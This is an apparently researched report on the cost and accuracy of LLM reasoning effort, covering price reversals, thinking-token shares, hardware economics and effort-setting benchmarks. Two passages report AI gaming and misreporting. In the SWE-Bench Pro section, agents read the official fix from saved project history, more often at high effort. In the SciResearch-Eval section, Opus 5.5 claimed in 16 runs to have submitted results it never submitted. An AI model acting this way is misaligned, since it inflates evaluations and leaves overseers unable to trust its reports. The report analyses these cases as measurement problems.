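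The March version of the paper compares eight models, which form 28 pairs, on nine tasks, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of these, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. The share ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, the academic multiple-choice test.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without thinking, is involved in 25 of these 55 reversals. In the most extreme of the 55, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro. Haiku cost less to use in 25 of its 36 comparisons with lower-priced reasoning models, so a general-purpose model can easily cost less than a reasoning model with a lower price per token.

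Among the seven models that used thinking tokens, there were 30 reversals in 189 comparisons, or 16%. More than half of these were between models with similar prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a list price only 11% below GPT-5.2's but cost more on all nine tasks. Large reversals between two reasoning models were less common than the headline figure suggests, but some of the cost differences were very large. Gemini 3 Flash cost six times as much as GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro, where it averaged about 24,000 thinking tokens per question, compared with about 600 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash averaged only about 16,600 on the much harder AIME problems, so it may have got stuck on some MMLU-Pro questions.

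The ranking also changes with the task. Gemini 3 Flash cost more than GPT-5.2 on four tasks and less on the other five. It cost about a quarter as much on SimpleQA, a test of short facts, and half as much over all 60 AIME questions, so the lottery question is not typical.

To find out what caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if thinking tokens were free. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. They also measured how well the price order matched the cost order with Kendall's τ:

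τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

When thinking tokens were excluded from the bill, the rank correlation between the models' prices and their actual costs rose from 0.563 to 0.873, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The remaining prompts and visible answers differ much less between models, so costs mostly follow prices. This is good evidence that thinking tokens cause most of the reversals, in which a model with a lower price costs more to use. It doesn't show that the extra thinking was wasted, because the study did not compare the models' accuracy. A buyer who cares about accuracy also needs to know the cost per correct answer.

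### Can a customer predict the cost?

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of predicting what a model would charge for a question it had not yet answered. They used 80% of the questions to build each method and the rest to test it:

- Predicting the model's average cost every time was off by 4.0 cents on average.
- Using the length of the prompt was off by 3.9 cents, so length told them almost nothing.
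- Averaging the costs of the five most similar earlier questions was off by 3.1 cents.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, even the last method was off by an average of 9.4 cents per question, nearly as much as the average cost of about 9.8 cents. It did better for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the average error was less than half the average cost. More advanced methods might do better still, but none could be exact, because the same model used up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens on one run of a question as on another.

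The total cost of a large batch is easier to predict than the cost of a single question. On several tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per question was more than twice the average. If the standard deviation is exactly twice the average, a trial of 100 questions estimates the average to within about 20%, and a trial of 400 to within about 10%. Chen and colleagues recommend running such trials on one's own work instead of relying on the price list.

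### Agents and the May revision

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a revised version that covers 12 tasks, including some in which the model works as an agent. In that version, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more over all the tasks. The revision changed the tasks and at least one of the models, so the rise from 21.8% to 32% doesn't show that reversals became more common between March and May.

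The revision attributes the cost differences mainly to thinking tokens and the number of turns, meaning how many times the model acts and reads the result. Some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same task. The revision calculates each cause's share using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the cost difference.

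Turns are expensive because an agent usually rereads its earlier work each time. Wani and colleagues explain that the input at each turn is the original request plus everything the model has kept from previous turns. If a request has 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, ten turns use 65,000 input tokens and twenty use 230,000. Doubling the number of turns here multiplies the input by about 3.5, although discounts on repeated input can reduce the effect on the bill. Hidden thinking doesn't always add to the input, since some providers don't carry it forward.

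### How much of the bill is thinking?

Wani and colleagues define the share of cost spent on thinking as

share = thinking tokens × output price ÷ total cost

Across all their runs with reasoning, the median share was 94.7%, and several runs exceeded 99%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, thinking accounted for 79% to 97% of the total cost of each of the seven models that used it. The share also rises with effort. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at extra-high.

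These shares are high partly because most of the benchmarks have short prompts and short answers, such as a letter or a number. Thinking will make up a smaller share of the cost when the prompt includes a long contract or the answer is a long report.

Turning thinking off would save less than 94.7% of the cost, because many models then write longer visible answers. For Qwen3-4B, it would cut output cost by 78%.

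### Cloud services and owned hardware

An organisation can run a model with published weights on its own machines instead of paying a provider for each token. Wani and colleagues tested six such models on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They put its total cost over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, at $1.013 million, or $0.00633 a second. Dividing by the number of tokens the server produced per second gives the cost per token. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran at 44,400 tokens a second, the result is $0.142 per million tokens. The last column shows how much of the time the server would have to be busy to match the cloud price:

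| Model | Cloud price per million | Owned server, per million | Cloud ÷ owned | Use needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20.0 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2.0 | 52% |

Owned hardware is thus 2 to 26 times cheaper, but only if the server is busy all the time. The server costs about $547 a day even when nobody uses it. At a cloud price of $3.60 per million tokens, $547 buys 152 million tokens, enough for about 15,000 questions at 10,000 tokens each. An organisation with fewer questions a day would spend less in the cloud. For Gemma 4 31B, an organisation would need to use almost 1.5 billion tokens a day before the server became cheaper than the cloud.

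Wani and colleagues acknowledge that cloud services may be cheaper for light or irregular use. They also work for Lenovo, which sells servers, so they have an interest in the result. The largest ratios depend heavily on what cloud providers charge. Qwen3.6-27B has the same cloud price as Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 15 times as many parameters. The researchers expect the gap between cloud and owned-hardware costs to shrink for newer models like Qwen3.6-27B as cloud prices fall. A buyer should check the price at the cheapest reliable host before relying on a ratio of 20. Buyers can't run models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on their own hardware.

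### Falling prices and rising bills

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. According to a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for about $0.0004, a 725-fold drop.

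That example works out at a fall in cost of more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. The rate is 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. It also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Epoch AI earlier analysed the price per token and found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

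Spending per question can rise even as the price of a given level of performance falls, because customers can switch to better models. Suppose a company pays $0.10 a question for the best model available. A year later, it could get the same performance for less than a cent. Instead it switches to the new best model, which charges the same per token but uses three times as many tokens, so it pays $0.30. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that much of the progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

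Bills don't automatically fall as new models come out. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models became only about 7% cheaper a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. After adjusting for ability, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because new models were more capable than older ones at similar prices. A customer who keeps the same model therefore gets little of the benefit, and one who switches to a new model at the same price per token will pay more if it generates more tokens.

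Zhu's 40% annual decline is much slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold decline, which is about 92% a year. One reason is that Zhu averages over the whole market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest option. But even the lowest price among models above a fixed level of ability fell by only 37% or 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. Epoch AI also counts how many tokens a model needs for each question, and its data go back further. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline. That attempt used token counts from the summer of 2026 and included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

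Contamination could make prices seem to fall faster than they do, because it makes a high score cheaper to reach without any gain in ability. When Zhu removed six benchmarks with signs of contamination, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 40% to about 29%, and the new interval included zero. Epoch AI's figure is probably vulnerable to the same problem because it also depends on benchmark scores.

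### Do reasoning models still charge more per token?

When reasoning models first appeared, they cost more per token as well as using more tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of token prices from Wuhan University, compares input prices per million tokens:

| Quarter | Reasoning models | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
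| October to December 2024 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| January to March 2025 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| April to June 2025 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

The average ratio of 31.5 is a poor estimate of how much extra customers paid for reasoning. Du's price history has only 62 records for 2020 to 2026, so each quarter has very few models. The $15 is the price of OpenAI's o1, and the $0.55 is the price of DeepSeek's R1. The other models include small, cheap ones, so the ratio also reflects differences in size and quality. GPT-4o cost $5 at its release in May 2024, so o1 was about three times as expensive as OpenAI's general-purpose model, rather than 83 times. By mid-2025, OpenAI charged the same for o3 as for GPT-4.1.

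Du argues that the high price of o1 reflected market power rather than the cost of reasoning, since otherwise no company could have profitably offered R1 at $0.55. R1's price doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit, and R1 may have been cheaper to run. But the technical case for a higher price per token is weak, because producing a thinking token takes essentially the same computation as producing any other token at the same point in a text.

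For models with several effort settings, the extra price per token has now largely disappeared. Zhu's data use one posted price for all of a model's settings, and Chen and colleagues note that running GPT-5.2 at high effort doesn't change its price per token. The higher setting costs more only because the model generates more tokens.

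## Does raising a model's reasoning effort reliably raise its accuracy?

A higher effort setting nearly always gives higher accuracy on exam questions, although the last increases often add little. It fairly often gives a lower score on long agentic tasks, but many of these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

### The gain from one more step

Someone choosing between two settings needs to know the marginal gain, which is what the extra effort adds:

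marginal gain = (accuracy at the higher setting − accuracy at the lower setting) ÷ extra tokens or money

A large gain from low to medium effort can make high effort look worthwhile even when it adds little over medium. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right at low effort with 1,000 tokens per question, 80% at medium with 3,000, and 81% at high with 13,000. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points per thousand extra tokens from low to medium, but by only 0.1 from medium to high. Averaged over the whole range from low to high, the gain is 2.6 points per thousand.

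Wani and colleagues instead apply their Token Economy Score to single steps. The token factors below follow from their other figures:

| Model | Test | Step | Change in points | Tokens grew by a factor of about | Return on the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra-high | +2.3 | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra-high | +1.5 | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra-high | −0.5 | 3.3 | −0.15 |
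| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | High to extra-high | +1.3 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | High to extra-high | +0.3 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | +2.4 | 1.6 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to max | −1.7 | 2.7 | −0.62 |

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2's return on raising reasoning effort from none to extra-high is 0.98, almost break-even. But the last step, to extra-high effort, more than tripled token use and lowered accuracy by half a point.

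The table is better evidence that the top settings add little than that they lower accuracy. Wani and colleagues suggest that overthinking caused the two drops, but the 1.7-point drop on GPQA is only three or four of its 198 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The score also overstates the value of late steps because it doesn't account for absolute token counts. DeepSeek's last step on Humanity's Last Exam has a return of 1.53, compared with 1.24 for the earlier steps combined. But the last step gained only about a sixth as much accuracy per extra token as the earlier ones, because at high effort the model was already writing about 20 times as many tokens as it did without reasoning.

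### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at nearly every effort setting they offer. The models answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times each and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times each. They also worked as agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that require changes to real software projects. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting and left out the max setting of the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price.

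These four rows show how different the results can look, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Benchmark and model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% (14–38) | 75.7% (65–85) | 85.3% (75–94) | 94.7% (89–99) | 96.7% (93–99) |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% (77–86) | 78.8% (74–83) | 84.6% (80–89) | 88.8% (85–92) | 90.0% (86–94) |
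| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% (56–75) | 76.4% (67–84) | 76.4% (67–84) | 85.4% (77–91) | 82.0% (73–89) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected), Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% (36–64) | 56.8% (42–70) | 52.3% (38–66) | 47.7% (34–62) | 50.0% (36–64) |

As effort rose, Sonnet 5 stayed near 50% on SWE-Bench Pro but improved on GPQA, so the flat SWE-Bench Pro result reflects the task or the size of the test more than the model. With 44 tasks, each confidence interval is about 28 points wide, and the test could easily miss a real gain of ten points.

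The next table covers all eight models. Each cell gives the accuracy without reasoning, at the lowest reasoning setting and at the highest one tested:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3, 75.7, 96.7 | 64.0, 81.8, 90.0 | 39.3, 49.4, 70.8 | 40.9, 47.7, 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3, 89.7, 97.0 | 72.6, 86.1, 89.8 | 60.7, 65.2, 74.2 | 52.3, 50.0, 61.4 |
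| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3, 96.7, 99.7 | 82.4, 91.0, 93.1 | 66.3, 76.4, 82.0 | 43.2, 59.1, 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7, 72.3, 97.3 | 81.8, 78.8, 90.0 | 75.3, 57.3, 75.3 | 50.0, 56.8, 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0, 86.3, 90.7 | 66.7, 89.4, 91.9 | 58.4, 71.9, 71.9 | 50.0, 54.5, 43.2 |
| Inkling | 25.7, 77.7, 94.3 | 67.4, 65.3, 87.9 | 42.7, 31.5, 37.1 | 43.2, 25.0, 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | –, 65.7, 90.7 | –, 84.2, 94.3 | –, 77.5, 73.0 | –, 54.5, 70.5 |
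| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0, 96.3, 95.3 | 73.4, 89.8, 89.9 (high) | 65.2, 56.2, 69.7 | 56.8, 54.5, 72.7 |

Counting every step from one reasoning setting to the next, apart from DeepSeek's last step on GPQA, gives a clear split between exams and agent work:

| Benchmark | Accuracy rose | No change | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
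| SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 12 | 1 | 7 |

Accuracy fell in 2 of 39 steps up in effort on the exams and in 10 of 40 on the agent tasks. Part of the difference is noise, because each agent task ran only once. Between high and extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than half the time. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with four runs of each task, the researchers found such reversals at about the rate that chance would produce. The drops show that a single run at higher effort can fail where a lower setting succeeded, but they don't show that the extra effort caused the failure.

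The rules may also have put high effort at a disadvantage, because a correct SWE-Bench Pro solution counted as a failure if it cost more than $5, and the Terminal-Bench tasks had time limits.

Turning reasoning on at its lowest setting does not reliably raise accuracy. It lowered accuracy in 9 of 28 comparisons, and Sonnet 5 lost 18 points on Terminal-Bench. Sonnet 5 probably did worse because its effort level also fell. For the "none" setting, the researchers disabled thinking but apparently didn't set an effort level, which defaults to high, as in Moon's test. The comparison would then be between high effort without thinking and low effort with it.

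### Higher effort can also find the answer key

The SWE-Bench Pro results above come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, each project's saved history could contain the official fix for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues removed the history, restricted internet access and reran the same tasks.

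Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the eight models' scores by an average of 26 points in the original test, but by 8 in the corrected one. Sol's gain fell from 16 points to zero, and Sonnet 5's gain of 25 points became a loss of 7. Most of the original gain probably came from better searching for an existing answer rather than better programming. The same could happen on any test where an agent can access the solution.

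### What the extra effort costs

A model could in principle stop early on easy tasks at any effort setting. To test whether models do this, Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort gained nothing. From low to extra-high effort, the average cost on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5-fold for Sol and 3-fold for Sonnet 5. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the most expensive setting cost 42 times as much as the cheapest.

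Longer reasoning explains only part of the increase in cost. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60. The model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, rereading its history each time. Many of the additional steps were checks. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did more checking at high effort, both on tasks they solved at both settings compared and on tasks they failed at both.

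### Business data and word senses

Two other tests show how much the gain depends on the model and on the room for improvement. *Argo-Bench* simulates a food delivery company in New York, with a database of 235 tables. Its 210 tasks include forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and cutting budgets, and the simulation scores each decision from its consequences. These are average scores out of 100:

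| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Each increase in reasoning effort raised the Claude and GPT models' scores, though Opus 5.5 gained 17 points from the first increase and only 4 from the last. Gemini 3.8 Flash peaked at medium, but its later drop of 0.7 points is far too small to attribute to effort, because each task ran once per setting and the 95% intervals for the scores reach up to 8 points either way. Qwen's scores may have stayed flat because longer reasoning fills a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle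 at once, sooner. All 65 runs that filled the window were Qwen's.

On one task, only Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got everything right, all at extra-high effort, and all three failed at every lower setting. The agent has to work out which customers were members when the company sent them an offer. Members whose card is declined lose their benefits after seven days, but their contract looks active for about two weeks longer. Many runs relied on the contract dates and got the counts slightly wrong. The three models succeeded by checking their definition of a member against orders that had received a member discount.

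More effort didn't make up for an unclear request. When asked where to cut courier bonuses, GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort optimised the wrong quantity and scored 0. The average score on this task across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some of them. That gain is larger than any model in the table made from low to extra-high effort.

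The smallest gains come from labelling word senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models 4,861 words in context and asked them to choose the right dictionary sense. For example, "fields" around a country church means enclosed farmland, not battlefields or open plains. From low to extra-high effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.6%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 92.2% to 91.8%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3 points from low to high effort.

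GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. Experts often disagree about the hardest items, so some of its remaining "errors" may be matters of opinion. The study also gives the cost of each setting:

| GPT-5.5 setting | Accuracy | Cost per million words | Points gained per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95.0% | $5,040 | – |
| Medium | 95.2% | $6,077 | 0.19 |
| High | 95.2% | $7,718 | 0 |
| Extra-high | 95.6% | $10,700 | 0.13 |

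At low effort, a correct label costs about half a cent on average. Raising effort from low to extra-high adds 6,000 correct labels per million for an extra $5,660, or about 94 cents per additional correct label. That price is uncertain because the 0.6-point gain amounts to only 29 of the words tested.

### When most of the gain comes late

Stopping once a step up in effort adds little can miss later gains. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) found a case where stopping at high effort would miss most of the benefit. An agent has to measure properties of a material, such as how well it conducts heat, by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In the hardest tasks, the simulator leaves out a real feature of the sample, such as a glued joint inside it, so the fit can look good and still give the wrong answer. For each property, the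 agent states a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

These are the results for Opus 5.5 on the 38 tasks with missing physics:

| Setting | Ranges containing the true value | Median output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (default) | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| High | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Extra-high | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Max | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |

An agent could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the researchers also used a score that rewards narrow ranges and heavily penalises misses. On that score, high effort was 2.9 times better than medium, and extra-high was 28 times better. More effort also helped the model identify the missing physics, which it did in 35% of runs at medium effort, 65% at high and 92% at extra-high.

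The accuracy gained per thousand extra tokens still fell, from about 9 percentage points for the step to high effort to 0.5 for the step to extra-high. The late jump in accuracy appears because the settings are unevenly spaced, with extra-high using nine times as many tokens as high. Names such as "high" and "extra-high" are therefore a poor guide to how much more thinking the next step will bring.

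The dip at max effort came mostly from the test's cap on input tokens. Across all tasks, including the easier ones, Opus reached the cap in 33 of 198 runs and never submitted its results, although in 16 of those runs it said it had. With twice the token budget, Opus submitted results in 22 of the 33 runs, and the share of ranges containing the true value rose to 99%.

Higher effort didn't help every model. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings. GPT-6 Astra was right 94% of the time at its default effort setting with only 3,300 tokens, because it designed gentler experiments in which the flawed simulator was accurate. A model with a better method can reach the same accuracy as another model with far fewer tokens.

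### When low effort costs more

A low setting can cost more per solved task if it fails often or takes many more turns. Sun and colleagues found an extreme case in the DeepSWE data. They estimated what would happen if a model tried each of the 113 tasks once and, if it failed, once more. The table shows the success rate and the cost per solved task that follows from their figures:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
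|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $1.04 | 57.1%, $0.54 | 70.6%, $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $1.75 | 64.6%, $2.62 | 72.0%, $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $2.83 | 76.8%, $4.94 | 79.9%, $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $8.69 | 59.0%, $18.63 | 64.2%, $27.43 |

Luna cost about three cents per task at low effort, but it failed so often that each solved task cost more than at extra-high effort. The other three models solved enough tasks at low effort to make it their cheapest setting per solved task.

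Extra turns can make a model more expensive to run with reasoning off, even when it succeeds. On one set of agent tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. These tasks cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning, because the input charge rose about twelvefold.

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, show that an agent can need many more turns when conditions change. They gave agents 28 software tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to find out what each tool did by trying it. Sonnet 5 needed about 26 actions to complete five tasks with ordinary names, 116 with scrambled names, and 194 when a quarter of the names changed places between tasks. When the researchers added random timeouts and short deadlines to the name changes, Sonnet 5 never completed all five tasks, and it called outdated names more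 than five times per task.

An agent that got the wrong tool could find the right one in at most six extra calls, provided its notes were up to date, because the seven names that moved had swapped places in a ring. If it called the file reader's old name and got the network tool, it could look up the network tool's old name and call that next, then do the same with each tool it got until it reached the file reader. The agents generally didn't discover this method and searched through the tools one by one. Higher effort raised their completion rates, but mainly by letting them search for longer, which used many more tokens.

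### Choosing the effort for each question

If easy questions need little thinking and hard ones need a lot, it would be best to choose the effort separately for each question. Sun and colleagues first had the models choose their own effort setting after reading the task but before starting it. The models' choices were no more reliable than random ones.

Starting at low effort and retrying at the highest effort only after a failure matched or beat the accuracy of always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark. It also lowered the median cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, but it made DeepSeek V4 Flash 88% more expensive.

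The comparison favours retrying because it allows two attempts and counts a task as solved if either succeeds. In the DeepSWE table, two attempts at extra-high effort solved more tasks than starting at low effort, but cost more. Starting at low effort also requires a reliable way to check the first answer, which software tests can often provide.

A model can also learn which questions need reasoning. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, trained a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters to do this when turning plain-language questions into database queries. They began by labelling the training questions:

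1. Have the model answer each question 16 times directly and 16 times with written reasoning.
2. If all 16 direct answers are correct, label the question "direct".
3. If at least one direct answer is wrong and at least one reasoned answer is correct, label it "reason".
4. Discard the remaining questions.

The researchers then trained the model on one correct answer per question, written in the style of its label. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer the better of two answers. If direct answers to a question were always correct, they ranked the direct answer higher even when the reasoned one was also correct.

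The table compares the result with models trained always to answer directly or always to reason. The tests are Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of database questions, and the scores are for a single answer to each question:

| Training | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct, both stages | 84.2%, 33 tokens | 57.6%, 55 tokens |
| Always reason, first stage only | 84.6%, 236 tokens | 56.9%, 321 tokens |
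| Always reason, both stages | 69.1%, 234 tokens | 54.0%, 325 tokens |
| Chooses for itself, both stages | 86.2%, 176 tokens | 58.2%, 265 tokens |

The model that chose whether to reason used 24.6% fewer tokens on Spider and 18.3% fewer on BIRD than the model that always reasoned and had the same two stages of training. It also answered 17.1% and 11.5% faster. Its large lead in accuracy is misleading because the second stage of training sharply lowered the accuracy of the model that always reasoned. Its lead over the first-stage version of that model is 1.6 points on Spider and 1.3 on BIRD.

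Compared with answering directly, choosing when to reason raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Spider and used more than five times as many tokens. On BIRD, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and used almost five times as many tokens. The labelling rule may partly explain why the model still reasoned so much. The rule labelled a question "reason" even if the model answered it correctly in 15 of 16 attempts without reasoning and in only one of 16 with reasoning.
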